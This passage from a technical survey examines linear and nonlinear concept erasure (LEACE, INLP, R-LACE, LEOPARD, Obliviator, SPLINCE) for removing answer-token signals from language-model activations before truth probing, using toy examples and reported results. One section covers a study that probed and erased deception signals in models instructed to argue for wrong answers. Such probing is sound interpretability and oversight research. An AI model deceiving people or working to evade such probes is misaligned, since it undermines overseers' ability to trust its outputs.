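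Suppose an edited activation is a single number. For Yes texts it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. For No texts it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both means are zero, so the number is linearly guarded, and a logistic regression fitted to enough data will give it no weight. Yet the rule "Yes if the number is positive" is 90% accurate, and ranking texts by the number gives an AUROC of 0.81. The example is artificial, but any activations with a long tail on one side could produce a milder version. *Null It Out* defines guarding by accuracy, which is a stronger requirement in cases like this one.

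If Yes texts and No texts have the same mean activation, a truth probe's average raw score (the weighted sum before the squashing function) must also be the same for both groups. The probe may still label a larger share of one group as true, so it is worth comparing those shares directly.

Someone may also be able to recover the erased token from a later classifier's output instead of from the activation. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, study this for log-linear models, which turn affine scores into probabilities and include logistic regression as the two-class case. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a two-class model trained on guarded activations can't recover the erased label. With more than two classes, they show how to construct a model that recovers it indirectly.

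A model that predicts several classes of some other label can reveal the token. In the earlier case of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or −1, the token is their product, and the mean activation is zero for both values of the token. Suppose a four-class model is trained on another label, such as topic, that happens to correspond to the four combinations of signs. Each class needs only an affine score, such as $x_1+x_2$ for the combination where both are +1. The predicted topic then identifies the combination, and therefore the token. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the step from topic to token is a lookup, not an affine function of the activation.

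The two-class result is reassuring for ordinary truth probes, which have only two outputs, but only if its assumptions hold. In the example with values of 1 and −9, a truth probe with its threshold at zero would reveal the token in 90% of cases, even though the means are equal. The result also doesn't cover probes that choose among four answers, such as A, B, C and D.

Guardedness also applies to a dataset as a whole and may not hold within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a set of biographies may be guarded for gender even though gender can still be recovered from the nurses' biographies alone. The token can likewise leak within the true texts alone. To address this conditional leakage, Ravfogel and colleagues fit each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen task class.

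All these results also assume that the class means are known. A researcher has to estimate them from a sample, so after erasure the means will be only approximately equal on new texts. The theorem doesn't rule out that a nonlinear classifier could recover the erased information. A small neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP.

### Erasing deception, and how many directions it takes

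Some researchers apply linear erasure to the signal a probe is supposed to detect, to learn how the model represents it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this with deception. They asked six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained logistic regressions on the final activation to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The best probes were over 90% accurate.

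Boxo and colleagues ran INLP against the deception label and trained new linear classifiers after each projection. Accuracy took about 20 rounds to fall to chance in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Because the classifiers were new each time, this is good evidence that linearly readable information survived the early rounds. They conclude that the models have many directions that encode deception and suspect that more capable models will have even more.

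The number of INLP rounds is a poor way to count directions, though. By the LEACE theorem, removing one direction is enough to guard any two-valued label. The two-coordinate example needed two rounds because the noise was correlated, even though the class means differed along only one direction. Larger models have longer activation vectors, and so more correlated noise, which could partly explain the rise from 20 to 100. It is also unclear how much of what the probes detected was deception. The models were following an instruction to defend an answer, which Boxo and colleagues acknowledge may not capture true deception.

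### Erasing correctness, and which probe gives the score

*The Confidence Manifold* applies R-LACE and INLP to the difference between correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA and reports very different AUROCs for the two methods.

| Model | Before erasure | After R-LACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
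| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

To interpret these scores, we need to know whether they come from the original probe or a new one. In the two-coordinate example, the original probe computes $x_1 - 0.5x_2$. After LEACE, this is $0.5x_2 - 0.5x_2 = 0$ for every text, so its AUROC is 0.5. It is also zero for every text after one round of INLP, but a new probe still scores 65%. When the original probe falls to chance, we therefore know that the edit removed the direction it used, but a new probe may still find the signal in other directions.

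The reported INLP scores almost certainly come from new classifiers. INLP fits one in every round, and the first round's classifier would give all texts the same score once its direction was removed. The paper reports that GPT-2's AUROC on training data fell only from 1.00 to 0.94 after the first direction was removed, which is possible only with a refitted classifier. The scores of 0.58 to 0.75 are therefore evidence that linearly readable information about correctness remained after 32 rounds.

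The paper's description of the R-LACE experiment doesn't specify whether the probe was refitted. If it was, the scores near 0.5 show that no comparable linear probe can rank correct answers above incorrect ones after the edit. Otherwise, they show only that R-LACE disabled the original probe. The first reading is plausible, since R-LACE hid gender in BERT by removing one direction when 32 or more rounds of INLP would not have been enough. Confirming it would require training a new probe on the edited activations and testing it on unseen questions.

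Even a confirmed score of 0.5 wouldn't show that a model stores correctness in a single direction. Suppose 100 coordinates each carry the same weak signal with independent noise. The class means then differ only along the direction in which all the coordinates rise together, and projecting out that direction makes the means equal in all 100. *The Confidence Manifold* makes a similar point. It estimates at most five dimensions, using a separate experiment rather than erasure. The experiment swaps parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers and measures whether a classifier's prediction changes with them.

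## What survives linear erasure, and can stronger methods remove it?

After LEACE, the Yes texts and the No texts have the same mean activation, but their activations can still differ in other ways, such as how widely they spread around that mean. A nonlinear classifier can exploit such differences, and a linear one can too, to a lesser extent, if someone sets its threshold by hand.

### Same mean, different spread

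Suppose Yes and No are equally common, and one coordinate $x$ of the edited activation is normally distributed with mean 0 for both. Its standard deviation is 1 for Yes texts and 2 for No texts. A logistic regression fitted to enough data gives $x$ no weight and outputs 50% for every text. But large values of $x$, positive or negative, are more likely to come from No texts. The two densities cross at

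$$|x| = \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2} \approx 1.36.$$

The best rule is therefore to answer No when $|x|$ exceeds 1.36. It is right for 83% of the Yes texts and 50% of the No texts, or 66% overall. Ranking the texts by $|x|$ gives an AUROC of 0.70.

The one-sided rule "No if $x$ exceeds 1.36" correctly classifies 91% of the Yes texts and 25% of the No texts, or 58% overall. The rule is linear, but the LEACE theorem doesn't exclude this result, because the theorem covers only convex losses and accuracy is not one.

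Small differences in spread can add up across coordinates. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 for Yes and 1.05 for No. Any one coordinate predicts the token with only about 51% accuracy, but the sum of their squares predicts it with about 99%. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so they contain far less independent information.

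In practice, nonlinear attackers recover a lot of the erased information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models on photographs of faces, to remove attributes such as blond hair or a big nose. Small neural networks trained on the edited activations still detected the attributes in photographs of new people. Averaged over 85 test cases, their AUROC was between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the model. Linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, which is low but still above chance.

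### Equal means on one sample only

The linear attackers beat chance at least partly because LEACE equalises the means only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues give a rough calculation of what remains on new data. Let $n$ be the number of texts used for fitting, $p$ the share that end in Yes, and $d$ the number of coordinates, and measure everything in whitened coordinates. The estimated difference between the class means is the true difference $\delta$ plus a sampling error $\xi$, and each coordinate of $\xi$ has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. LEACE removes the estimated direction, $\delta + \xi$. This leaves a part of the true difference that equals $-\xi$ apart from its component along the removed direction, and its squared length is about

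$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

If the token signal starts out strong, its exact strength has no effect on the leakage, which depends on the number of coordinates relative to the number of texts. For Gaussian classes, a linear score pointing exactly along the leftover difference would have an AUROC of $\Phi\big(\sqrt{(d-1)/(2np(1-p))}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses this formula for activations of 4,096 numbers with balanced tokens.

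| Texts used to fit LEACE | Highest linear AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82 |
| 20,000 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54 |

A real attacker does worse than this because it has to estimate the leftover direction from its own limited data. In the face experiment, LEACE was fitted to roughly 93,000 images with 768 coordinates each. For these values, the formula gives 0.55 for an attribute that half the people have and 0.58 for one that a tenth have, consistent with the measured averages. Datasets for truth probes are often much smaller. Sturgeon and colleagues used 1,600 statements, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in a typical activation. The approximation fails there because so few texts can't determine the covariance matrix that LEACE needs.

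An experiment on chest X-rays separates this effect from other kinds of leakage. He et al. wanted to hide whether an X-ray showed a chest tube. Among patients without a collapsed lung, they had only about 100 images with a tube to estimate the direction to remove. They used a variant of LEACE that equalises the means of images with and without a tube within this group. On new patients from this group, a logistic regression still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.651. When they added the test images to the data used to fit the edit, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

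A linear probe that scores 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure is no evidence that the erasure worked. The class means are exactly equal on that data, so the best logistic regression is a constant, which has an AUROC of 0.5. He et al. got exactly 0.5 for every attribute and model, including those where a neural network scored 0.9. Testing the same probe on new texts doesn't help, because it outputs the same constant for them. As after adversarial training, the probe used to test the erasure must be trained on separate data.

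Finite-sample leakage is less serious for a truth probe than the table suggests, because the leftover difference is spread over thousands of directions and a linear probe uses only one. If that direction is independent of the sampling error, the token shifts the probe's average score by about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ standard deviations, which is 0.014 for 20,000 balanced texts and 0.05 for 1,600. The risk is greater if a researcher fits the edit on one dataset and trains the probe on another in which the token predicts truth, because training could then align the probe with the leftover difference.

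### Erasing in a richer feature space

In the example of unequal spread, a logistic regression given $x^2$ as a second input would find the best rule. An obvious remedy is to compute such extra features and apply linear erasure to them too. Kernel methods do this without computing the features explicitly. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two activations and corresponds to an inner product in a much larger feature space. The Gaussian kernel, for example, corresponds to infinitely many features.

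*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that kernelized erasure removes gender reasonably well if the attacker uses the same kernel as the eraser. Attackers that used a different kernel or a neural network still recovered gender.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in a feature space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space, because the features can still hold nonlinear patterns. For example, suppose $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability for Yes texts. For No texts, it is 0 half the time, and otherwise $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ with equal probability. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so no logistic regression on $x$ and $x^2$ can beat a constant guess. Yet the groups have no value in common, so a lookup table on $x$ identifies the token every time.

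### Matching whole distributions

Newer methods use kernels differently. Instead of editing the kernel's features, they edit the activation and use the kernel to check whether the edited Yes and No activations have the same distribution. The usual check is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For edited activations $z$ and a kernel $k$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_{\text{Yes}}, z'_{\text{Yes}}) + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_{\text{No}}, z'_{\text{No}}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_{\text{Yes}}, z_{\text{No}}).$$

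Squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Several methods instead minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is a constant multiple of squared MMD when the label has two values.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes LEOPARD, a method that searches for an orthogonal projection that minimizes the MMD between the groups. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The search has trouble with strong linear signals, so the better version first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

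LEOPARD was compared with two earlier methods, FaRM and its kernel version KRaM. Both train a neural network to spread out the activations within each group, so that the groups stop forming separate clusters. The test used BERT's activations on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, and neural networks were trained to recover the erased information.

| Edit to BERT's activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
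|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Constant guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Each of these methods brings a nonlinear attacker's accuracy close to that of a constant guess, but also lowers profession accuracy by 14 to 29 points. On the same kind of data, R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers and lowered profession accuracy by only 0.2 points.

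How much useful information these methods remove along with the signal depends on the data. On tweets with equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment, KRaM and FaRM lowered dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both. With 15 dimensions left, attackers still recovered dialect with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. LEOPARD is a projection, which can only delete directions, so to remove a signal encoded nonlinearly across many directions, it has to delete them all.

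The gender scores in the table may also overstate how well the methods remove gender. Akbari and colleagues tested FaRM, KRaM and other methods on BERT activations with several nonlinear attackers and reported the best attacker's score. After the most thorough method, that score was still 8 points above a constant guess, compared with only 3 points for KRaM in the table. The two teams trained the erasers separately, so the difference could come from the training or from the attackers.

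Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to lower the statistical dependence (measured by HSIC) between the edited activation and the unwanted label, while keeping the activation's dependence on useful information high. Between rounds, it rearranges the activation to make the useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve. On every dataset, classifiers trained to recover the unwanted label from the edited activations performed close to the level of always guessing the same label.

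*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a simpler method that keeps more of the useful information than Obliviator. As in Moyer and colleagues' objective, an encoder turns the activation into a vector $z$, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from $z$ and the label. Training lowers both the reconstruction error and the HSIC between $z$ and the label. On the biographies, attackers recovered gender with about 56% accuracy, and profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when it was also trained on the profession labels.

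That result is a little weaker than it looks. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. On activations from a newer model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was still around 63% in the comparison they report, although profession accuracy was also higher, at 81%.

They also prove that if the decoder reconstructs every activation perfectly and $z$ is independent of the label, then $z$ keeps as much information as any label-free function of the activation can. The proof assumes that the rest of the information in the activation is independent of the label. It doesn't show that training achieves perfect reconstruction or makes $z$ independent of the label.

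### How much perfect erasure has to cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on what any method can keep. Let $h$ be the activation, $t$ the token, and $z$ the edited activation, computed from $h$ alone. Erasure is perfect if the mutual information $I(z;t)$ is zero. In that case

$$I(z;h) = I(z;h \mid t) \le H(h \mid t).$$

The equality follows from the chain rule for mutual information, because $z$ contains no information about the token beyond what $h$ contains. If $z$ keeps more than $H(h \mid t)$ bits about $h$, it must leak at least one bit about the token for each extra bit.

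The limit is mild for an answer token. If half the texts end in Yes and the activation fully determines the token, then $H(h \mid t)$ is $H(h)$ minus 1 bit, so perfect erasure could in principle remove that bit and keep everything else. The large losses on the biographies must therefore have other causes. One is that gender and profession are correlated. Another is the choice of erasure method, since some methods keep much more information than others at the same level of leakage.

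The paper also derives functions that reach the limit under certain conditions on the data, called perfect erasure functions. It assumes that the set of possible activations is finite and that no activation occurs with both tokens. In the simplest case, all activations are equally likely and there are as many Yes activations as No activations. We can then pair each Yes activation with a No activation and give both the same output. The output shows which pair the activation came from, but not which member of the pair it was. When the probabilities are uneven, finding the best way to match activations is computationally hard, so the paper uses a fast approximation.

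This kind of pairing is a problem for truth probes because the pairs can be formed in many ways. Suppose that, in the balanced set of contrast pairs, each activation holds only the correct answer and the token. Pairing the two halves of each question keeps the correct answer but loses truth. If true texts ending in Yes are instead paired with true texts ending in No, and false texts are paired the same way, truth is kept and the correct answer is lost. Both pairings erase the token perfectly and keep exactly one of the two bits, so an eraser optimized only to preserve information could use either pairing.

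Simai and colleagues' objective has the same ambiguity. Given the token, a decoder can recover the correct answer from truth as easily as truth from the correct answer. An encoder trained this way might therefore itself compute truth, as a nonlinear encoder can in adversarial training. A linear edit can't, which is a good reason to accept its weaker guarantee when studying the language model.

### Refitting LEACE while the encoder trains

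*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for linear erasure against nonlinear attackers. It trains an encoder to compress an image or sound into 128 numbers, which a transmitter sends over a noisy channel. The receiver should be able to perform one task, such as judging whether a person is smiling, without learning a private attribute such as sex.

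If LEACE stays fixed while the encoder trains, the encoder can move the private information into directions that the edit doesn't cover. The training procedure therefore refits LEACE every five epochs, with a separate edit for each value of the task label. It also uses an adversary with gradient reversal, an MMD penalty, and a limit on how much information the encoder passes on.

After training, they fitted new neural-network attackers and compared the attackers' accuracy with that of the best guess from the task label alone.

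| Task and private attribute | Attacker, full method | Attacker, no protection | Label-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; sex | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.580 |
| Gender; race (7 groups) | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.189 |
| Spoken word; speaker (10 groups) | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.127 |

In all three cases, the attackers did no better than someone who knew only the task label. On the face images, even a larger attacker with ten times as much training reached only 0.535, compared with 0.572 without the protection. Refitting also kept the encoder useful. It recognised smiles with 0.863 accuracy, compared with 0.607 when Eid and colleagues applied LEACE only after training.

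Erasure probably doesn't explain the attackers' low scores, though. They were already below the reference without any protection, and only the difference for sex is statistically significant. When Eid and colleagues switched off every privacy term but kept the rest of their system, the attacker scored 0.553, the same as with the full method. A deeper attacker trained on the finished encoder averaged 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across runs. The speaker groups were also arbitrary, not based on how people sound. With groups based on acoustic differences, the attacker scored 0.226 with the full method and 0.233 without protection, which is not a significant difference.

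A score below the reference doesn't rule out leakage either, since an attacker may fail to use even the task information in the vector.

Erasing the answer token for truth probes would also be harder than what these encoders did. They were trained from scratch on a task that didn't require the private attribute, so they could leave it out. An eraser has to remove a signal that is already there, because a language model's activation at the answer identifies the token almost perfectly.

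### What independence would require

A method that completely removes the answer token makes the edited activation $z$ independent of that token, so $z$ has the same distribution for Yes texts as for No texts. Equivalently, every bounded function of $z$ has the same average in both groups. Linear erasure guarantees equal averages only for affine functions, a much smaller class.

For balanced tokens, the accuracy of the best possible attacker measures how far $z$ is from being independent of the token. Any real attacker's true accuracy is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. If an attacker predicts the token better than chance on new texts, $z$ is not independent of it, but failed attacks don't prove independence, however many are tried.

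A whole set of attackers can miss a signal if the token is the product of 30 random signs, rather than two as in the earlier example. Any 29 of the signs carry no information about the token. The signs have over a billion combinations, so an attacker trained on 20,000 texts would probably never see the same one twice, and ordinary neural networks learn such products badly. But someone who suspected a product could find it from a few dozen texts by solving them as a system of equations.

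Milder cases occur in practice. Simai and colleagues tested an edit that shifts the activations of toxic text so that their mean and covariance match those of non-toxic text. New attackers recovered toxicity from the edited activations with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8% before the edit. But the edit is invertible, and after the researchers undid it, attackers reached 84.9%. Most of the information that seemed missing was still in the edited activations, in a form that was harder to learn.

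How much can be recovered also depends on the type of attacker. After Simai and colleagues applied their eraser to a set of tweets, a neural network recovered dialect with 52.9% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each text with the most similar ones in the training set, reached 57.3%.

They also tested independence directly, without training an attacker. The test computes the HSIC between the edited activations and the dialect labels, then shuffles the labels 500 times to see how large the HSIC would be by chance. They ran it on 20 separate subsamples of each of two tweet datasets. If the signal were gone, the test would be expected to reject independence in about 1 of 20 subsamples. With 5,000 tweets per subsample, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. With 2,000 tweets, it did so in 4 of 20 on each,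 and with 1,000, in none.

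## What if the answer token is correlated with the truth?

Erasing the answer token is safest when the token doesn't predict the truth, as in the balanced contrast pairs. But researchers often want to probe a model on its own answers. A capable model's answers are mostly right, so the token predicts the truth, and erasing it also removes part of the signal the probe is supposed to detect.

### A model that is right 90% of the time

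Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. Yes is the correct answer to half of them, and the model gets 90% of each half right. A researcher trains a probe on the activation at the model's answer token to predict the correct answer, hoping to catch the ten mistakes. A probe that detects only whether that token is yes or no would have an AUROC of 0.9.

Suppose the activation consists of two numbers. The token number $t$ is +1 if the model answered Yes and −1 if it answered No. The truth number $u$ has a mean of 1 when the correct answer is Yes and 0 when it is No, whatever the model answered, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. On its own, $u$ predicts the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.92. The ideal edit would delete $t$ and keep $u$.

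LEACE instead removes the whole difference between the mean activations of the Yes texts and the No texts. The correct answer is Yes for 90% of the Yes texts and 10% of the No texts, so $u$ averages 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The means therefore differ by 0.8 in $u$ as well as by 2 in $t$. LEACE removes the combined direction $(2, 0.8)$, and a linear probe can then use only $u - 0.4t$.

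| Correct answer | Model's answer | Texts | Average of $u$ | Average of $u - 0.4t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| No | No | 45 | 0 | 0.4 |

The Yes texts and the No texts now both average 0.5, as linear guardedness requires. But the gap between the two common kinds of text has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, and the highest scores go to questions that the model wrongly answered No. Before the edit, the best linear probe could combine $t$ and $u$ and had an AUROC of 0.98. After the edit, the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.67, much less than the 0.92 that $u$ achieved alone.

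The loss grows with the model's accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | AUROC of the token alone | Linear probe after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The top row also describes balanced contrast pairs. If the researcher writes both answers after every question, the correct answer is Yes for half the Yes texts and half the No texts. The average of $u$ is then 0.5 in both groups, so LEACE removes only $t$ and leaves the truth number unchanged.

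Researchers can also remove the correlation by training the probe to predict whether the model's answer is right. In the original 100 texts, the model is right in 90% of its Yes answers and 90% of its No answers, so the token doesn't predict whether the answer is right. But a linear probe can't compute this from $t$ and $u$, because it depends on whether the two match. The model would have to represent the match itself, and the training data would include only ten wrong answers.

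### Classifiers that use more than they need

The toy example used exact means. INLP and adversarial training instead rely on a classifier to find the token. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a classifier can also pick up features correlated with the token, even when those features can't improve its accuracy.

The argument is about max-margin classifiers, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose the token number separates all Yes texts from all No texts. The Yes text nearest the boundary has a token number of 1 and a truth number of 0.5 (now measured from its average), and the nearest No text has −1 and −0.5. A classifier that uses only the token number leaves both at a distance of 1 from the boundary. One that also gives the truth number some weight can increase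 that distance to 1.12. Both classifiers are 100% accurate, but training selects the second because its boundary is farther from the nearest examples. The correlation only needs to hold among these examples, since the others are already farther from the boundary.

This also applies to logistic regression, which under mild conditions converges to the max-margin solution when the data is separable and there is no penalty. Answer tokens are a likely case because a probe can usually identify them from activations almost perfectly.

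Because of the tilt, INLP's first projection removes some of the truth signal and mixes the rest with the token signal. Later projections can't restore what was lost. Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the unwanted signal, because each was trained on data where that signal took only one value. An ideal eraser would leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. One task was to judge whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the unwanted signal. They varied the share of examples in which the contradiction and negation labels agree, from 50% (no correlation) to 100%. At every level above 50%, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two Twitter tasks, the classifier's accuracy ended below 60%.

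The task classifier stayed fixed throughout these tests, so part of the drop may come from a mismatch between the old classifier and the edited activations. In the synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without correlation, though it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP early was not a reliable fix. In the synthetic task with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing the unwanted feature in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any erasure. A truth probe's accuracy can therefore drop after INLP even if the probe never relied on the token.

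Adversarial training did no better. Kumar and colleagues show that an encoder that keeps the unwanted signal can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin, so the objective may favour the encoder that keeps the signal. To measure how much a classifier depended on the signal, they tested it and a clean classifier on examples that break the correlation and compared their accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the dependence on negation but did not eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter tasks. When they started from a clean classifier, adversarial training made it depend on negation.

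The adversary's accuracy is also harder to interpret here. For the negation task, it settled at a level that rose with the correlation instead of falling to 50%. This is expected because, in the 90% example, an adversary can predict the token 90% of the time from a vector that contains only the correct answer. If the adversary cannot get above 90%, removal may therefore have worked perfectly. If the best possible adversary were at 50%, the vector could not contain the correct answer in full.

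### Imputation and conditional leakage

Because the answer token is correlated with the truth, anyone who knows the correct answer can use it to guess the model's answer without seeing the activations. This kind of prediction is unavoidable, and He et al. call it imputation. It is more useful to measure conditional leakage, which is whether the activations also reveal the token among texts with the same correct answer. If they do, a truth probe can give two questions with the same correct answer different scores because the model answered them differently.

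Let $\beta$ be the share of Yes texts whose correct answer is Yes minus the same share among No texts. In the 90% example, $\beta = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Knowing only the correct answer, the highest AUROC for predicting the token is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2} = 0.9.$$

Some researchers, including Eid and colleagues, compare their attackers with a reference of this kind, based on the task label alone. A score above the reference proves conditional leakage, but a score below it proves little. AUROC compares pairs of texts with different tokens, and in the 90% example only 18% of those pairs share a correct answer. An attacker can be very good at telling the tokens apart in that 18% and still have a low overall score.

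The toy example shows how misleading this can be. After LEACE, ranking the texts by $u - 0.4t$ predicts the token with an AUROC of 0.52, far below the reference of 0.9. But among questions whose correct answer is Yes, $u - 0.4t$ averages 0.6 where the model said Yes and 1.4 where it said No. Ranking that group from low to high predicts that the model said Yes with an AUROC of 0.87. Before the edit, the truth number $u$ did not depend on the token within this group.

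### Why no eraser can satisfy both conditions

He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose a linear probe's average score depends only on the correct answer, and is $g_1$ for Yes and $g_0$ for No. In the 90% example, the average is $0.9g_1 + 0.1g_0$ for texts where the model said Yes, and $0.1g_1 + 0.9g_0$ for the others. The difference is

$$0.8\,(g_1 - g_0), \qquad \text{or in general} \qquad \beta\,(g_1 - g_0).$$

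Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the probe's average score doesn't depend on the correct answer. The average score of a linear probe on guarded activations can therefore depend on the correct answer only if it also depends on the token among questions with the same correct answer.

Stronger erasers don't remove this conflict. The same argument works for whole distributions of scores instead of averages: if the edited activation is fully independent of the token, any useful score computed from it must still depend on the token once the correct answer is fixed. In work on fair classification, this result is known as the incompatibility of independence and separation.

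With $\beta = 0$, the conflict disappears, but conditional leakage can remain. For example, the texts might be balanced contrast pairs, where the target is whether the text is true, and the edited activation might contain only the correct answer. Across all the texts, an attacker can then predict the token no better than chance. But among the true texts the token always equals the correct answer, so an attacker restricted to these texts recovers it perfectly. An attacker who finds the token within the true texts may therefore have found only the correct answer. This leakage doesn't help a linear probe rank true texts above false ones, so it is a smaller concern than leakage in correlated data.

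### Faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues measured both problems on images, using the task label in place of the truth and the attribute to hide in place of the token. Their 85 pairs of facial attributes had $|\beta|$ between 0 and 0.684. After LEACE, neural-network and linear attackers who also knew the task label could still detect the hidden attribute within each task class, with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left 91% to 97% of the original conditional leakage. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which LEACE isn't designed to remove. The linear part grew with the correlation, as the theorem predicts. For one image model, a linear attacker's AUROC within classes averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly correlated third.

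The chest X-rays are closer to the 90% example. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which treats it. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, and $\beta$ was about 0.77.

| Measure (AUROC) | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
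| Linear probe for a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network for a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The attacker's overall score after LEACE was 0.804, so comparing it with this label-only reference would have shown no leakage. Within each diagnosis, however, the attacker still scored 0.771.

LEACE also damaged the linear probe much as it did in the toy example. Before the edit, collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one. Afterwards they were much harder to detect, because the edit had lowered the scores of images with tubes. Pairs in which only one image had a tube accounted for 73% of the lost AUROC.

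To rule out finite-sample leakage, He and colleagues refitted LEACE on the same images they later attacked. A linear attacker still reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. These scores are fairly low, but according to the theorem, the signal they measure must remain for the linear probe to work.

A researcher can estimate the cost before erasing anything. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two task classes, in standard deviations, among examples with the same token. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for pairs that follow the correlation drops from $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$ to

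$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

In the 90% example, $\Delta = 2$, and the AUROC for questions that the model answered correctly drops from 0.92 to 0.61. For the face data, predictions made from unedited activations explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss. For the X-rays, the predicted loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128.

### What SPLINCE keeps

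The method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, now known as SPLINCE, tries to protect the task within the limits of linear guardedness. It looks for the smallest linear edit $P$ that meets two conditions,

$$P\,\Sigma_{ht} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{ht}$ is the covariance between the activations and the token, and $\Sigma_{hy}$ is the covariance between the activations and the correct answer. The edit removes $\Sigma_{ht}$ and leaves $\Sigma_{hy}$ unchanged. No such edit exists if the two point in the same direction.

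Keeping the covariance with the truth doesn't restore the signal that erasure lost. In the toy example, any edit that guards the token leaves only $u - 0.4t$. Its average differs by 0.36 between questions whose correct answer is Yes and those whose correct answer is No, compared with 1 for $u$. SPLINCE multiplies $u - 0.4t$ by about 2.8, which restores the gap to 1 but multiplies the noise by the same factor, so the AUROC is still 0.67.

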